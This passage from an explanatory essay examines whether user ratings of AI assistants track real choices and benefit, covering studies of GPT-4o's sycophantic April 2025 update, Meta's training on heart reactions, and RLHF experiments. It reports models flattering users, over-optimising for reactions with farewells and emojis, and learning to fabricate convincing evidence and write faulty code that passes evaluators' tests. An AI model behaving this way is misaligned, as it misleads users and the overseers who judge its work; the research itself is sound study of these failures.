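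- **The alternative had changed.** By January, most people were using GPT-5.2. OpenAI says that complaints about losing GPT-4o directly shaped this model and its predecessor, GPT-5.1, and that it had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Some people who preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August may have preferred GPT-5.2 to both.
- **The figure counts daily use by people who stayed.** It leaves out anyone who cancelled a subscription in August, and someone who used GPT-4o once a week would appear in the count on only one day in seven.

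The remaining users still cared. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that they protested again in February, partly because they found the newer model cold.

The protests, the blind tests and the usage figure are consistent with each other. A small group can care intensely about a model while raters as a whole are almost evenly split. Blind comparisons don't record how much a preference matters to someone, and blind raters can't judge a shared history with a model or the annoyance of rebuilding a routine. Platformer cites advice from people who work on Google Docs that users hate change. If so, users might have protested the loss of almost any familiar model.

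OpenAI could have separated these causes by offering both models at the same price to a random sample of users, including free users, and varying which model was already selected when they opened ChatGPT. It could then have checked which model each person settled on after several weeks, and whether blind ratings from the same users predicted those choices.

### What AI models expect readers to like

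Choice tests are slow, so a developer might prefer to ask an AI model what people will respond to. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Too Good to Be Real?*, using 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked the answers to each question by readers' votes, divided them into four levels of popularity, and asked AI models to write answers aimed at each level. They use "AI preference" to mean what the models change when they aim for a more popular answer, not how people rate AI.

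The team then scored all the answers on logic, emotional appeal and expression. In answers meant to be more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. But among real answers, those with more emotional appeal and memorable expression tended to be more popular, while those with more explicit reasoning tended to be slightly less popular.

The researchers trained a simple program to predict popularity from these scores. After training on AI-written answers, it ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly by the popularity they were written to achieve (a rank correlation of 0.947), but its ranking of real answers was almost unrelated to their actual popularity (-0.073). AI models asked to rank real answers directly did little better, with an average correlation of 0.182 for Claude and slightly below zero for DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Llama.

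Upvotes aren't choices in the strict sense, because a reader gives up nothing to cast one. They also depend on more than an answer's text. Ranking answers within each question removes the effect of a question's popularity, but an answer may still get more votes because its author is famous or posted first. So even a good judge of what people like to read might predict upvotes badly.

A further test compared AI-written answers with human-written ones. When 100 people chose which answer they would rather like or endorse, they picked the AI's in 60.4% of pairs, although they found it less human in 93.3%. Zhang and colleagues then used a program to cut excess explanation from the AI's answers. People preferred the revised answers to the human-written ones in 67.4% of pairs, but the difference from 60.4% could be due to chance.

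Nobody posted the AI answers on the sites, so we don't know how many upvotes they would have received. The study therefore can't tell us whether readers who say they like AI answers would vote for them. It does show that an AI model's judgments of which answers are popular can be consistent and still be wrong about real readers. A developer should check an AI judge against real choices before using it to forecast them.

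### Rankings and market shares

One way to test whether ratings predict choices would be to compare public rankings, which summarise millions of blind votes, with market shares, which summarise what people use. A published comparison is hard to find, and the closest work uses automatic benchmarks instead of votes. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how businesses use models through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models.

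They found that measured quality and price leave much of the pattern unexplained. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet they consistently processed less than 30% of the text sent through OpenRouter. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, cites similar findings by Nagle and Yue that OpenRouter users kept choosing closed models even when open ones were cheaper and performed better. Perhaps closed models have qualities that benchmarks miss and human raters would notice. But companies may also trust a familiar supplier more, or want to avoid the trouble of switching.

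A single overall ranking couldn't predict all these choices, because needs differ. Programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people translating text or role-playing mostly used much weaker ones. The shares also measure the amount of text processed, not the number of customers, so one company with a busy coding tool can outweigh thousands of people who ask short questions.

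*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses LMArena votes to estimate how much people value different features of an answer, then calculates which models they would choose and what those models are worth to them. By this estimate, the benefit to the average user rose by 38% between July 2024 and July 2025 if people pick the best model for every question, and by 54% if they stay with one company. Based on a survey in which Americans valued their use of AI models at $98 a month, these gains are worth $37.40 and $52.90 a month.

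Caoui describes the votes as revealed preferences, but visitors receive both answers whichever way they vote. The calculation therefore assumes that people would choose products the same way they vote on answers. Three other influences could easily make their product choices differ from their votes.

**Price** affects use even when quality is identical. Several companies may sell access to the same open model, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one of them cuts its price by 1%, use of the model through that company rises by slightly more than 1%. Raters comparing the answers would have no reason to prefer one company's over another's.

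**Defaults** can hide a strong preference. Suppose 60% of users would prefer model B in a blind comparison, but their application starts with model A and only 10% ever open the menu. If those 10% have typical tastes, B gets only 6% of the use. (These numbers are invented.)

People often keep using a model out of habit after a better one appears. In any given month, more than half of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' study used a single model, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use. But people do switch to new models. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had held only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier.

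A company that sells several models can measure these influences separately by offering the models at the same price, randomly varying which one comes first, and comparing new customers, who have no habits yet, with existing ones. If new customers mostly pick the model that wins blind comparisons while existing customers stay with the old one, the ratings correctly predicted the choice, and habit explains why the market share hasn't moved.

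## Using feedback from a deployed product

Market shares depend on price, defaults and habit as well as on an assistant's answers. The company that runs an assistant can measure what people like more directly by logging their feedback, from thumbs-up ratings to written complaints. This feedback costs almost nothing to collect, and it comes from people who were using the assistant for their own purposes.

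Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, that paid raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. User feedback also comes from far more people than a company could hire, which seems to help. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on feedback from real conversations. With the same amount of data, the models did better when the feedback came from ten times as many users.

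### Who reacts, and to what

Most users don't give feedback. Peng and colleagues had an AI model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and AI models. About 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Users of the Meta AI assistant leave a heart on about 0.1% of messages, which they have to do by pressing and holding the message.

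When few users react, a small group can outweigh everyone else. Suppose answer A satisfies 95% of users, but only one in 1,000 gives it a heart. Answer B satisfies 70%, but three in 1,000 give it one. B then gets three times as many hearts. A missing heart also means very little, since nearly all the users satisfied with A left none. A developer could reduce this problem by asking a random sample of users whether the answer helped, although many would ignore the question.

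Han and colleagues also found that heart reactions cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the AI model, and that people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

Users sometimes react badly when an assistant does the right thing. For example, a user may complain when the assistant refuses a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on that complaint learns to score the refusal poorly. Peng and colleagues used an AI model to find and correct 572 such cases in a dataset of about 186,000 examples. They then tested the smaller of their two reward models with and without the correction.

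| Training data | Prefers a refusal to an unsafe request | Prefers an answer to a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| With the correction | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model favoured answering almost everything, so it did better on harmless requests and much worse on unsafe ones. A mistake in 0.3% of the examples was enough to cause this, probably because few of the other examples involved refusals.

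### How Meta trained on hearts

To choose a signal, Han and colleagues first checked whether people's reactions on their first day predicted whether they would still be using Meta AI 8 to 14 days later, after adjusting for factors such as how many messages they had sent. The table shows how the odds of staying changed when a reaction was 10 percentage points more common.

| First-day reaction | Odds of staying multiplied by |
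|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

If 30% of users normally stay, multiplying the odds by 1.08 raises this to 31.6%. The team chose hearts because they had the strongest positive link to retention, were common enough to train on and were clearly positive. But the link is a correlation across users. Someone enthusiastic about AI may both give more hearts and keep using the assistant, so the figures don't show that training an assistant to earn hearts would keep more users.

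Next, the team trained a reward model on a million answers to estimate the chance that an answer would receive a heart. Hearts are rare, so the team raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data to 10%, about 100 times the normal share. In a test on later conversations, the reward model scored a randomly chosen answer with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time.

This figure may overstate how well the reward model distinguishes good answers from bad ones, because the two answers came from different conversations. A reward model can score well just by detecting the conversations in which people give hearts, such as friendly goodbyes.

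Han and colleagues tested whether training a reward model on single answers instead of pairs makes it less accurate. They took a public dataset of pairwise comparisons, randomly kept one answer from each pair and labelled it as a winner or loser. The resulting model was only 3% less accurate at ranking two answers to the same prompt than one trained on full pairs. However, random selection made winners and losers about equally common for every kind of prompt. Hearts are much more common in some conversations than in others, so the test was easier than learning from hearts.

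The team then checked whether the reward model could predict reactions to a new version of the assistant. For ten versions, they compared the average score the model gave each one on 10,000 prompts with the change in heart reactions in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.80 and 0.99, though even 0.80 is strong.

The result shows high predictive validity for one outcome, the same kind of reaction the reward model had learned from. It doesn't show whether the answers were correct or whether people chose the assistant over another. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. They also hadn't trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score would predict hearts for an assistant trained to raise it.

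In the last step, the team trained three versions of a Llama 3 model on scores from three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. The team gave helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same weights in every version but varied the weight for hearts. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score.

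### What the live test found

The team compared the three versions in an A/B test, randomly assigning users to a version and comparing what they did. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance is an effect of the version people received. Each version answered at least a million messages.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
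| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, even a million messages leave a lot of room for chance. At a rate of 0.1%, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. For rare events like these, the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum:

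- **Moderate:** 97 / √(1,000 + 1,097) = 97 / 46 = 2.1 standard errors
- **Aggressive:** 280 / √(1,000 + 1,280) = 280 / 48 = 5.9 standard errors

A difference of two standard errors is the usual threshold for ruling out chance, so the moderate version's gain only just passes. The true gain could plausibly be from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one.

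These calculations assume exactly a million messages per version and a baseline rate of exactly 0.1%. More importantly, they assume that each heart is independent of the others. This is doubtful because Meta assigned users, not messages, to versions, and one affectionate user may give many hearts. If every user who gave hearts gave exactly two, the standard errors would be 1.4 times as large and the moderate version's gain would drop to 1.5 standard errors. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant unless each of these users gave about nine. The evidence of a gain is therefore strong for the aggressive version but weak for the moderate one. Counting each user once, by whether they gave any hearts, would avoid the problem.

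Counting hearts per user would also remove another possible distortion. Both trained versions tended to close conversations, and they ended answers with about half as many questions as the baseline did. If people sent fewer messages as a result, the share of messages with hearts would rise even if nobody gave more hearts. Conversations would have to be 22% shorter to produce the whole 28% gain, so shorter conversations probably explain only part of the gain, if any.

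The farewells are a case of over-optimisation. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the aggressive version began to overuse phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" One user who typed gibberish got a goodbye every time. But even if the extra farewells earned hearts at the old rate, increasing their share of answers from 0.72% to 2.8% would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2%, so most of the gain must have another cause. Han and colleagues suggest tone, since the answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length barely changed.

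The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which were already among the uses that received the most hearts. The overall gain of 28% is an average across uses that improved by different amounts, so it would be a poor estimate of the gain for a company whose users mostly ask for help with spreadsheets.

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. If the scores are accurate, a drop of 0.07 means raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 means about 56%. The increase in safety violations is harder to interpret, because with 1,000 test prompts, for example, a difference of 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance.

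The live test doesn't show that the training made people stay longer. The aggressive version raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the link between hearts and staying were causal, and the odds of staying rose by 8% for every 10-point increase in the heart rate, this would raise the odds by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues warn that the farewells may please people in the short term but reduce long-term use.

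### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

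The update combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

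OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good before the release, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. The company trusted the users' reactions and released the update.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and started restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

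Hill and Valentino-DeVries report details that OpenAI left out, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation. The new version, called HH internally, stood out among a handful of candidates in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users too much. After the release, staff concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

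This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's account doesn't include the experiment that would confirm it, which is to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up is almost certain to do well in a test that counts them. HH also did better on return visits, which were a more independent measure. Checking users' reactions against another measure therefore helps only if flattery doesn't raise both.

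The A/B test may even have accurately measured what most users liked. The people who complained after the release were OpenAI's most vocal users, and they may have been no more typical than the people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Under OpenAI's published principles, its models were not supposed to flatter users, so the company had a reason to withdraw the update even if most people enjoyed it. On that view, the mistake was to use the test to settle how the assistant should behave.

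OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for flattery to its release process and improve its A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to the judgment of people who try the model themselves, and might let volunteers test some updates early.
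- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, also says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A user can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down within seconds, but satisfaction after three months depends on hundreds of answers, and it is hard to tell which of them caused it. Han and colleagues similarly warn that, with their own method, very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual answers.

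### What companies have done since

OpenAI kept using user feedback. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a December memo in which Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and called for better use of user signals. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company tracks whether people return because it shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits often do show this, but HH also brought people back.

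Meta has published more detail about its methods. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained small models to predict five signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user replied within ten minutes. Predictions of replies and thumbs-up mostly agreed with the reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons about which version was better. But the team decided that all such predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

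- **Users react late.** They often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer. The prediction therefore favours long answers over questions.
- **Users react at the end.** Many thumbs-up go to polite or flattering closing messages.
- **Some topics attract more positive reactions.** Romantic role-play and image requests, for example, have different ratios of positive to negative reactions, so the model can predict reactions from the topic without judging the answer.
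- **Moods carry over.** The model relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

Because of the first problem, an assistant trained on thumbs-up might write the man's letter to his sister without asking him anything first.

Nie and colleagues therefore kept paid raters' comparisons as the main reward. They used their predictions of replies and thumbs-up only to help pick the best of several sampled answers to train on. Selecting answers this way still rewards any bias in the predictions, but less strongly, because the assistant has fewer chances to exploit it.

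The team also ran a seven-day A/B test for each new version, measuring how regularly people used the product and how much they used it when they did. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both. The exception was version 12. The reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public, where the usual range was 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In the A/B test, people used the product 2.9% less. Version 12 also used many more emojis.

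Here the live test revealed a problem that the reward model's rising score had hidden. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning of over-optimisation. The test worked because the fault reduced use of the product, so it could not have caught a fault like HH's, which increased it.

Written feedback may be more useful than a heart because it often explains what went wrong. Peng and colleagues sorted users' follow-up messages into levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to clear approval, and trained reward models to predict the level. On one test of picking correct answers, their larger model scored 65.6%, the highest of the ten reward models they compared, including some about nine times its size. At predicting LMArena votes, it scored slightly below the best of the others (62.5% against 64.6%). The stronger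 showing on correctness fits the idea that people who write complaints are often pointing out errors. But they built their reward models from a newer language model than most of the others, which may explain part of the result.

Complaints can also provide test questions. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its GPT-5.5 Instant model on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI says the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. This use of feedback avoids much of the risk, because the flags only select the conversations, and users' approval doesn't determine whether the new answers count as correct.

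Such a test can still make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each make errors at random in 10% of conversations. If a company tests both on conversations where users caught the first model in an error, and counts the original errors against that model, it fails every time and the second model fails only 10% of the time, although they are equally good. The company can avoid this by having both models generate new answers to the flagged prompts and by adding a random sample of conversations that nobody flagged.

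## Testing ratings against what benefits people

People can like an answer, choose it and keep using the assistant without being better off. The man with the estranged sister may give a warm draft a thumbs-up, send it and never hear from her again. To find out whether the draft helped him, a developer needs a measure of benefit. The developer also has to work out whether a rater could have judged that benefit on first reading the draft.

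| Benefit | How to measure it | Could a rater judge it on the spot? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Compare the answer with a known solution, or run the code | Yes, with enough time and a way to check |
| Time saved | Allow help on a random half of tasks and time them all | Rarely, because he can't see how long the task would have taken without help |
| Freedom from regret | Ask the person again after he has acted on the answer | No |
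| Wellbeing | Randomly assign people to different assistants and question them over several weeks | No, he only knows how he feels now |

### Answers that look right

Correctness should be the easiest benefit for raters to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes answers more correct or only more convincing. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 3,800 words by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers could check the answers because several people had worked through each passage without a time limit, and each programming problem came with about 34 automatic tests.

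The team trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their human evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Then 45 evaluators judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

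| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased the share of correct answers in any of the three cases, but it made the wrong ones harder to spot. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase in evaluators' errors. After the model was trained on judgments of similar arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of its answers, up from 42.9% and worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

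The trained model produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't less careful with them.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model gave more correct answers, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the choice of reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

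Evaluators had only three minutes for a passage that takes most people about 15 minutes to read, and with an hour they might have caught many of the errors. But voters on public ranking sites often spend only about a minute on a comparison, so the time limit was not unrealistic. The models were small and are now several generations old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

For code and mathematics, the obvious remedy is to reward correct results directly, but the tests must be thorough because the models in this experiment learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple ones. For other questions, a developer can give raters more time, or have an AI model point out possible errors or argue for the opposite answer. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had seldom tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal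 activity. It had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment.

### Whether help saves time

A programmer can run a piece of code and see that it works, but he can't tell from this whether the assistant saved him time. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others each had help from one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat.

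The team treated accepting a suggestion, or copying code from the chat, as a sign of preference, rather than collecting pairwise comparisons. They also asked people at the end to rate the model's helpfulness. The table combines the chat and suggestion versions of each model, except in the column for accepted suggestions. People without AI took about 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness out of 10 |
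|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | -78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | -64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | -60 seconds | | 6.9 |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not match performance. Their main evidence is that CodeLlama-34b seemed to save much more time than the smaller CodeLlama-7b but received lower ratings. Participants complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about twice as long to arrive.

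This evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only GPT-3.5 saved people a statistically significant amount of time compared with working without AI. In chat, people with CodeLlama-34b finished tasks 22.8% faster than people with CodeLlama-7b (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%), but the differences between these two models in accepted suggestions (p = 0.19) and copied code could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 had both the largest time saving and the highest acceptance rate. The study is a good reason not to assume that acceptance measures time saved, but it covers too few models to show that the two are unrelated.

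Checking whether people keep the suggestions they accept is an easy improvement on counting acceptances. Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to read it more easily, then delete it. Over the next minute, accepted code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed in people's programs more often than accepted code from CodeLlama-7b. This pattern fits the time savings better than the acceptance rates do.

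People's own estimates of how much time they saved can be misleading too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The 16 software developers in the trial had an average of five years' experience on their projects. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task.

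| Estimate | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | -39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | -38% |
| Developers' forecast | -24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | -20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they took 80 minutes with AI, but they actually took 119. The measured result also came from the developers, who recorded how long they spent on each task. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. A user who gives an answer a thumbs-up because he thinks it saved him an hour is also guessing how long the task would have taken without AI.

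The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply to other programmers, because these developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had high standards.

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

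METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the real time savings were probably larger. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

Holding back tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would reduce the time by 5% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three, so it would save 21.5% overall. If he keeps those three out of the experiment because he can't face doing them without AI, the experiment will find a saving of only 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

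In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Leaving out these tasks could have made AI look worse than it was. But it doesn't easily explain why developers misjudged how AI affected the tasks they did complete, unless some were thinking of all their work when they answered.

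The follow-up therefore suggests that the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of newer tools, but it gives no reason to trust people's estimates of the time they save, which METR still calls potentially quite unreliable.

Working time is also an incomplete measure of benefit. Some developers in the second experiment said that the quality of their code, or how much testing and documentation they did, depended on whether they could use AI. Others said they took on different kinds of tasks with AI. For a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately about increases in the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ widely, for example when someone uses AI to quickly build a tool he would never have bothered to build otherwise. But the survey's answers are self-reports too, and METR warns that people find such complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately.

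### Advice about other people

Personal advice has no automatic test or obvious finishing time. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, described at the start, flattery raised ratings but made people less willing to repair a relationship. Participants were discussing their own conflicts, though, and nobody could say who had been in the wrong.

Two of the three experiments in the version published in *Science* partly avoid this problem. Cheng and colleagues took four conflicts posted on a Reddit forum, where users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the writer and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum.

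| Experiment | Effect of flattery on belief in being right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +62% | -28% |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +43% | -21% |
| Participant's own conflict | +25% | -10% |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. Writing an apology is closer to behaviour than ticking a box, but nobody sent these messages, and it is easy to apologise to an imaginary person.

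In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering model with one they had instructed to treat what the person had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore show the difference between an assistant that approves and one that condemns. Flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, criticism may have made them more willing, or both. The experiments had no neutral condition to separate these effects, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. People may also have rated the flattering model higher because they disliked being scolded, and they might have rated a tactful, honest reply just as highly.

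Still, the experiments give two reasons to doubt that raters can correct for flattery themselves. People described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. The researchers also told some people that a human had written the reply and others that AI had. Those told it was AI rated the reply lower, but the researchers found no sign that flattery influenced them less.

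Anthropic's study of Claude conversations looked at real use instead. Sharma and colleagues searched for three ways in which an assistant could lead people away from the facts or their own values:

- **Distorted beliefs**, when the assistant confirms a doubtful claim, such as that a user's colleagues are spying on him.
- **Distorted value judgments**, when a user lets the assistant decide what is right or whether someone is a good person.
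- **Distorted actions**, when a user hands over a personal decision or sends a message that the assistant has scripted.

An AI model classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. As described at the start, users gave more thumbs-up than average when they handed over decisions and far fewer when they regretted the result. The same pattern held for value judgments.

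By contrast, conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs received more thumbs-up than average, and so did those in which users had already come to believe something false. This makes sense because, unlike someone who regrets sending a message, someone who now believes that his colleagues are spying on him doesn't know that anything went wrong and thinks the assistant helped him see the truth.

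The low ratings for regretted actions partly result from the method, because the classifier used expressions of regret to help identify those actions. The study also can't show that distortion caused the higher ratings. People who ask an assistant to settle every question may give high ratings in general, and the researchers couldn't observe how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

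The team also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, like the users, gave higher ratings to answers that take over someone's judgment. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial conversations chosen to elicit such answers, then selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples. This would have made the behaviour more common if the reward model favoured it and rarer if the model penalised it, but the rate hardly changed. The reward model, trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, did not clearly favour this behaviour, but using it to train an assistant would not have removed the behaviour either.

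Measuring effects on wellbeing requires random assignment and repeated contact. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials designed for this purpose. The researchers built five versions of the model Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. To do this, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards warmth, and added it in different amounts:

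steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

A λ of 1 gives the warmest version, 0 leaves the model unchanged and -1 gives the coldest. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that they perceived the change as even steps and that the steering didn't make answers less coherent.

The five versions are the same model apart from the steering, so researchers can attribute differences between randomly assigned groups to the steering. Testing five amounts of warmth can also show whether people do best with a moderate amount, which a test of only the two extremes would miss. Because people use the assistant more than once, researchers can separate the effect of a first conversation from the effect of repeated use.

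A developer could use the same design to test ratings by recording each person's rating on the first day, measuring wellbeing several weeks later, and checking whether the version with the best early ratings also led to the best wellbeing. The developer would need a group without an assistant to find out whether any version was better than none. Comparing happy and unhappy users of an existing product wouldn't answer the question, since people who are already lonely may seek out a warm assistant.

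### Rating in hindsight

If raters can't foresee the consequences of an answer, one solution is to show them the consequences before they rate it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes doing this with a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The assistant gives advice, a simulation produces an outcome, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing that outcome. The reward model then learns from these ratings.

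Suppose a woman asks a shop's assistant whether a laptop will run her design software. The assistant doesn't know. It can say yes, which pleases her, or admit that it isn't sure and suggest a more expensive laptop that will certainly run it. The table shows invented ratings out of 10 that she might give the two answers if the software turns out not to work on the first laptop.

| Answer | Rating at once | Rating after using the laptop |
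|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it will" | 9 | 2 |
| "I'm not sure, but this other one will" | 6 | 7 |

An assistant trained on immediate ratings learns to say yes, while one trained on later ratings learns to admit uncertainty. In simulations of three kinds of consulting task and in experiments with people, training on later ratings left users significantly better off than training on immediate ones, and satisfaction remained high. This suggests that developers don't always have to sacrifice users' satisfaction to benefit them. But helping someone choose a product is a favourable case, because the customer's goal is clear and the outcome follows quickly.

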